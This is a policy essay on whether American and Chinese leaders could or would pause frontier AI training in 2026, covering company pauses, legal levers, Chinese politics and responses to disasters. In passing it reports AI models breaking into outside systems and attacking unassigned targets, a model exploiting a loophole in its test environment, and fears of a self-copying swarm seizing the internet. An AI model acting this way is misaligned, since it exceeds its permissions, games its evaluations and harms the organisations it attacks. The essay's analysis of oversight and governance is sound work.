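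The government could act quickly because it was withholding its own money. It stopped work under federal contracts, but asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. HHS could only encourage researchers without federal funding to join. Agency heads could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government expected its review to take 12 months, but it took more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so withholding federal money would have much less effect on OpenAI than it had on a university virologist.

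In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training. In July both disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of them by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

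Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped training altogether. Smaller training runs continued at OpenAI, and its engineers reviewed the interrupted work item by item to decide what could safely restart. The episode shows that a laboratory can interrupt major training quickly and restart it without disaster, which removes one possible excuse for ignoring an order to stop. It also shows that an inspector would need a lot of detail, because "stop training" could mean many things inside a company that runs hundreds of experiments at once.

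The companies themselves decided when to begin and end these pauses, and the government relied on what they told it. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to halt work on new models if its safety measures fell behind, but it weakened the pledge in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. The June export order, which Anthropic followed under protest, is a better test of whether companies would obey the government.

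### How long a pause would last

A Chinese leader who can stop AI training by decree can also restart it, and nobody inside China could hold the state to its word. The regulators answer to the Party, and the courts will not hear a challenge to a policy of this kind. If the leadership quietly exempted a military project or let a favoured company resume early, there would be no independent agency to object and probably no newspaper to report it. Official attitudes to technology companies have already changed once since the Ant affair. In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting meant to encourage private business.

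American executive action can be reversed just as easily as Chinese policy, as happened with Biden's AI order and the restrictions on Fable. Chinese policies can also last a long time when the leadership stays committed to them. The one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, and the ban on bitcoin mining is still in force, though officials enforce it unevenly. Xi has led the Party since 2012 and faces no election, whereas an American president has at most eight years in office. Still, an American executive policy can outlast the president who made it. The gain-of-function pause continued for 11 months after Obama left office.

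A pause enacted by Congress would be harder to undo than a Chinese decree or an executive order, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone, but he can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and kept extending the deadline for about a year. Trump did this publicly, but if Beijing stopped enforcing a pause, Washington might not find out for months.

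## Whether the leaders would want to

Vance's worry that China would carry on while America paused assumes that the Communist Party, after years of catching up in AI, would never agree to fall behind. In September, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research group Omdia, similarly called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

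The events of 2026 support Su's view that Chinese leaders would refuse a slowdown on American terms, but they are much weaker evidence on whether those leaders would refuse one whatever the terms.

### The exchange over pacing

The argument about slowing AI began among staff at American companies. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories petitioned the US government in late July to help "pace" the industry, a week after news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

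Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that in 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

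In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the Global Times, a Party newspaper, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes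 with Chinese open-source models. But Xiao also takes the dangers seriously, and argued in 2025 that the two countries should build trust to address "existential risks" from AI.

Later that week Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a different reason for carrying on. He told reporters in Shanghai that American laboratories have far more compute and may see risks that Chinese ones cannot. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel those risks. Xu also called for a balance between developing AI and managing risk (Stan 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from faster development.

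Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the state on AI strategy, gave the last major reply at a forum in Hong Kong at the start of December. "Development is paramount," he said. Kanchwala (2026) reports Gao's view that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. The article is titled *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but neither Gao, an adviser, nor Xu, a businessman, could commit China to anything.

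### What Beijing turned down

Under the slowdown Amodei offered, China would also lose access to chips and stay behind. A government could refuse that and still accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally. But some of the Chinese replies reject any slowdown. Xu argues that Chinese laboratories must speed up to find out what the dangers are, which would apply whatever terms Washington offered.

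Xi has expressed more worry in public than Xu. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements, including one from 2023 by China's ambassador to the United Nations, who wanted to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, wants an international agreement and picked statements that favour one. At the July conference, Xi also praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity", but there is no way to shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download.

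In September China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the authorities also released the framework in English, and quotes its description of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. That description is very close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

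Officials may still rank the dangers differently. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that he put threats to social stability such as deepfakes and influence operations first, then cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction. The state can deal with deepfakes by controlling what companies release and what users post, so it would have little need to stop the training of models.

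Xi and Trump met in Washington in late September. They agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control. By December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Kanchwala notes that November's APEC summit in Shenzhen seems to have passed without further talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

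None of this amounts to a Chinese offer to limit training. But Washington does not seem to have offered Beijing an equal slowdown either, so nobody knows how Xi would respond to one. Even if Washington made that offer, Chinese suspicion would be a problem. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report based on the Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are trying to contain China.

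Gao did say he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which might be the beginning of a conditional pause. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the same forum that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross such a limit.

### Growth when behind, control when strong

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that the Party puts growth first when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control over China's technology companies when it feels strong. The economy matters too, because it can absorb a crackdown more easily in a boom. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

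| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in some areas, such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines and investigations of technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer chatbot rules, more influence for economic planners |
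| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Unsettled |

In the last period, the two influences worked against each other for the first time, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would be stronger. They saw early signs of control, such as officials in Zhejiang province screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. The Manus order and the wider travel curbs of 2026 fit the same pattern.

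If they are right, China would be most willing to restrain its laboratories once it had caught up. American chip controls, which are meant to keep it from catching up, would then make a Chinese slowdown less likely. Anthropic has argued the opposite in an essay about what the world might look like in 2028. It expects the best chance of engaging China on safety to come if the United States defends its lead in compute.

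The theory rests on only three policy changes, which roughly coincided with the pandemic and a property crisis. It also explains control in general, which need not slow anything down. Even in the crackdown of 2020–22, regulators targeted share listings, monopolies and what algorithms showed people, and did not try to slow AI research.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a weaker China seeks a treaty because it is losing and a treaty would bind the stronger side as well. This is compatible with Singer and Sheehan's theory, although it sounds like the reverse. A government that is behind might loosen the rules on its own companies while asking its rival to accept limits on both sides, which is roughly what the fictional China does.

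The scenario also depends on Chinese leaders believing that they will fall behind for good. A treaty that froze both countries at their current level would suit them in that case, but not if they expected to catch up next year.

### The gap in late 2026

In the spring, China had good reason to expect to catch up. Hajdari reports that in March, Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one. The comparison covers models that people could use at the time, and Xu said of the American companies that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are.

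By November the outlook was worse for China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and regain its old pace only in 2028. The analyst Wei Sun attributed the delays to the chip controls (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Money was also tighter after the valuations of Chinese AI companies fell, as CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) reported in October.

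China is already slowing down to some extent, without any order from Beijing. Some analysts call the chip controls a form of pacing that the United States has forced on China. But this kind of slowdown does little for safety, since a laboratory with fewer chips may well cut its safety work first. Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability.

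The next year should be a fair test of both accounts. If the gap keeps widening, Singer and Sheehan's theory predicts lighter rules and more state help for the laboratories, while *AI 2027* implies that Chinese diplomats will start asking for mutual limits. Gao's remarks in December fit the first prediction, but they are weak evidence because people in Chinese policy circles have talked like this for years. In 2023, for example, a leading legal scholar titled an article on the chatbot rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

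### American leaders

President Trump does not want a pause either. In mid-September, shortly before he hosted Xi, he called the fear that AI might cause human extinction a "hoax". His administration also wants other countries to buy American AI. In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to promote American products and to describe efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

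American arguments against slowing down depend heavily on fear of China. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A president who took that question seriously would have more room to slow down, because a lead of a few months is worth giving up for safety if it confers little power, but perhaps not if it decides who dominates the world.

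American AI companies also have a financial reason not to pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Amodei, called for restraint. A halt to training would threaten the growth that investors are paying for. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's proposal and has since said that OpenAI lost ground to competitors by slowing its own work.

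Even the best-known American advocate of slowing down opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His requests to Congress include testing, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The plan that Chinese officials rejected was much milder than a pause.

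The two countries differ more in who can put pressure on their leaders. Staff at American laboratories can sign petitions or resign in public, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did when he quit in September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Campaigners can raise money for candidates, and one political fund, Guardrails Alliance, supports limits on AI. Hyams (2026), who wrote *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, sits on its board. Congress has bills before it and could in principle pass one over a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

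Chinese engineers have some of the same worries but far fewer ways to act on them. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu expects AI to match his own skills within a year, and writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He breaks off a passage about communism in case the censors object. He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and thinks everyone should have cheap access to the best AI, so he is not an obvious supporter of a campaign to slow down.

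Pressure on Chinese leaders sometimes works. Protests against the Zero COVID lockdowns broke out in November 2022, and the government dropped the policy within weeks. Scholars and companies got the 2023 chatbot rules softened, though they were pushing for less control. The most likely advocates of a slowdown are a few scientists who have access to officials and can try to persuade Xi, but cannot overrule him. One of them, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

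### After a disaster

A serious accident could change leaders' minds in either country. Su told the Guardian that China's central authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control.

Central authority helps only once leaders know what has happened. In Wuhan at the end of 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January. Three days later the government closed off the city of 11 million people. An AI system copying itself across the internet could do a great deal during a similar delay of several weeks.

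The incentives inside Chinese AI companies are not reassuring. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly know things that could count as state secrets, and an engineer in that position would hesitate to tell an outsider that a model had escaped. Some bad news does get out. Thorbecke mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy". She also says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, though the report came from an American firm, Frontier Security. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting.

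Bad news spreads more freely in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins themselves, and they had reason to expect that staff or victims would otherwise talk. Getting the news to the president is therefore a smaller part of the problem than it is in China. In February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, while telling the public that it was under control. A president who has called the danger a hoax might be slow to act on a warning about AI, however quickly it reached him.

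The two governments could use their new channel to warn each other, if officials chose to send a warning and the other side answered. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on a crisis line. Gong wants the two sides to begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.
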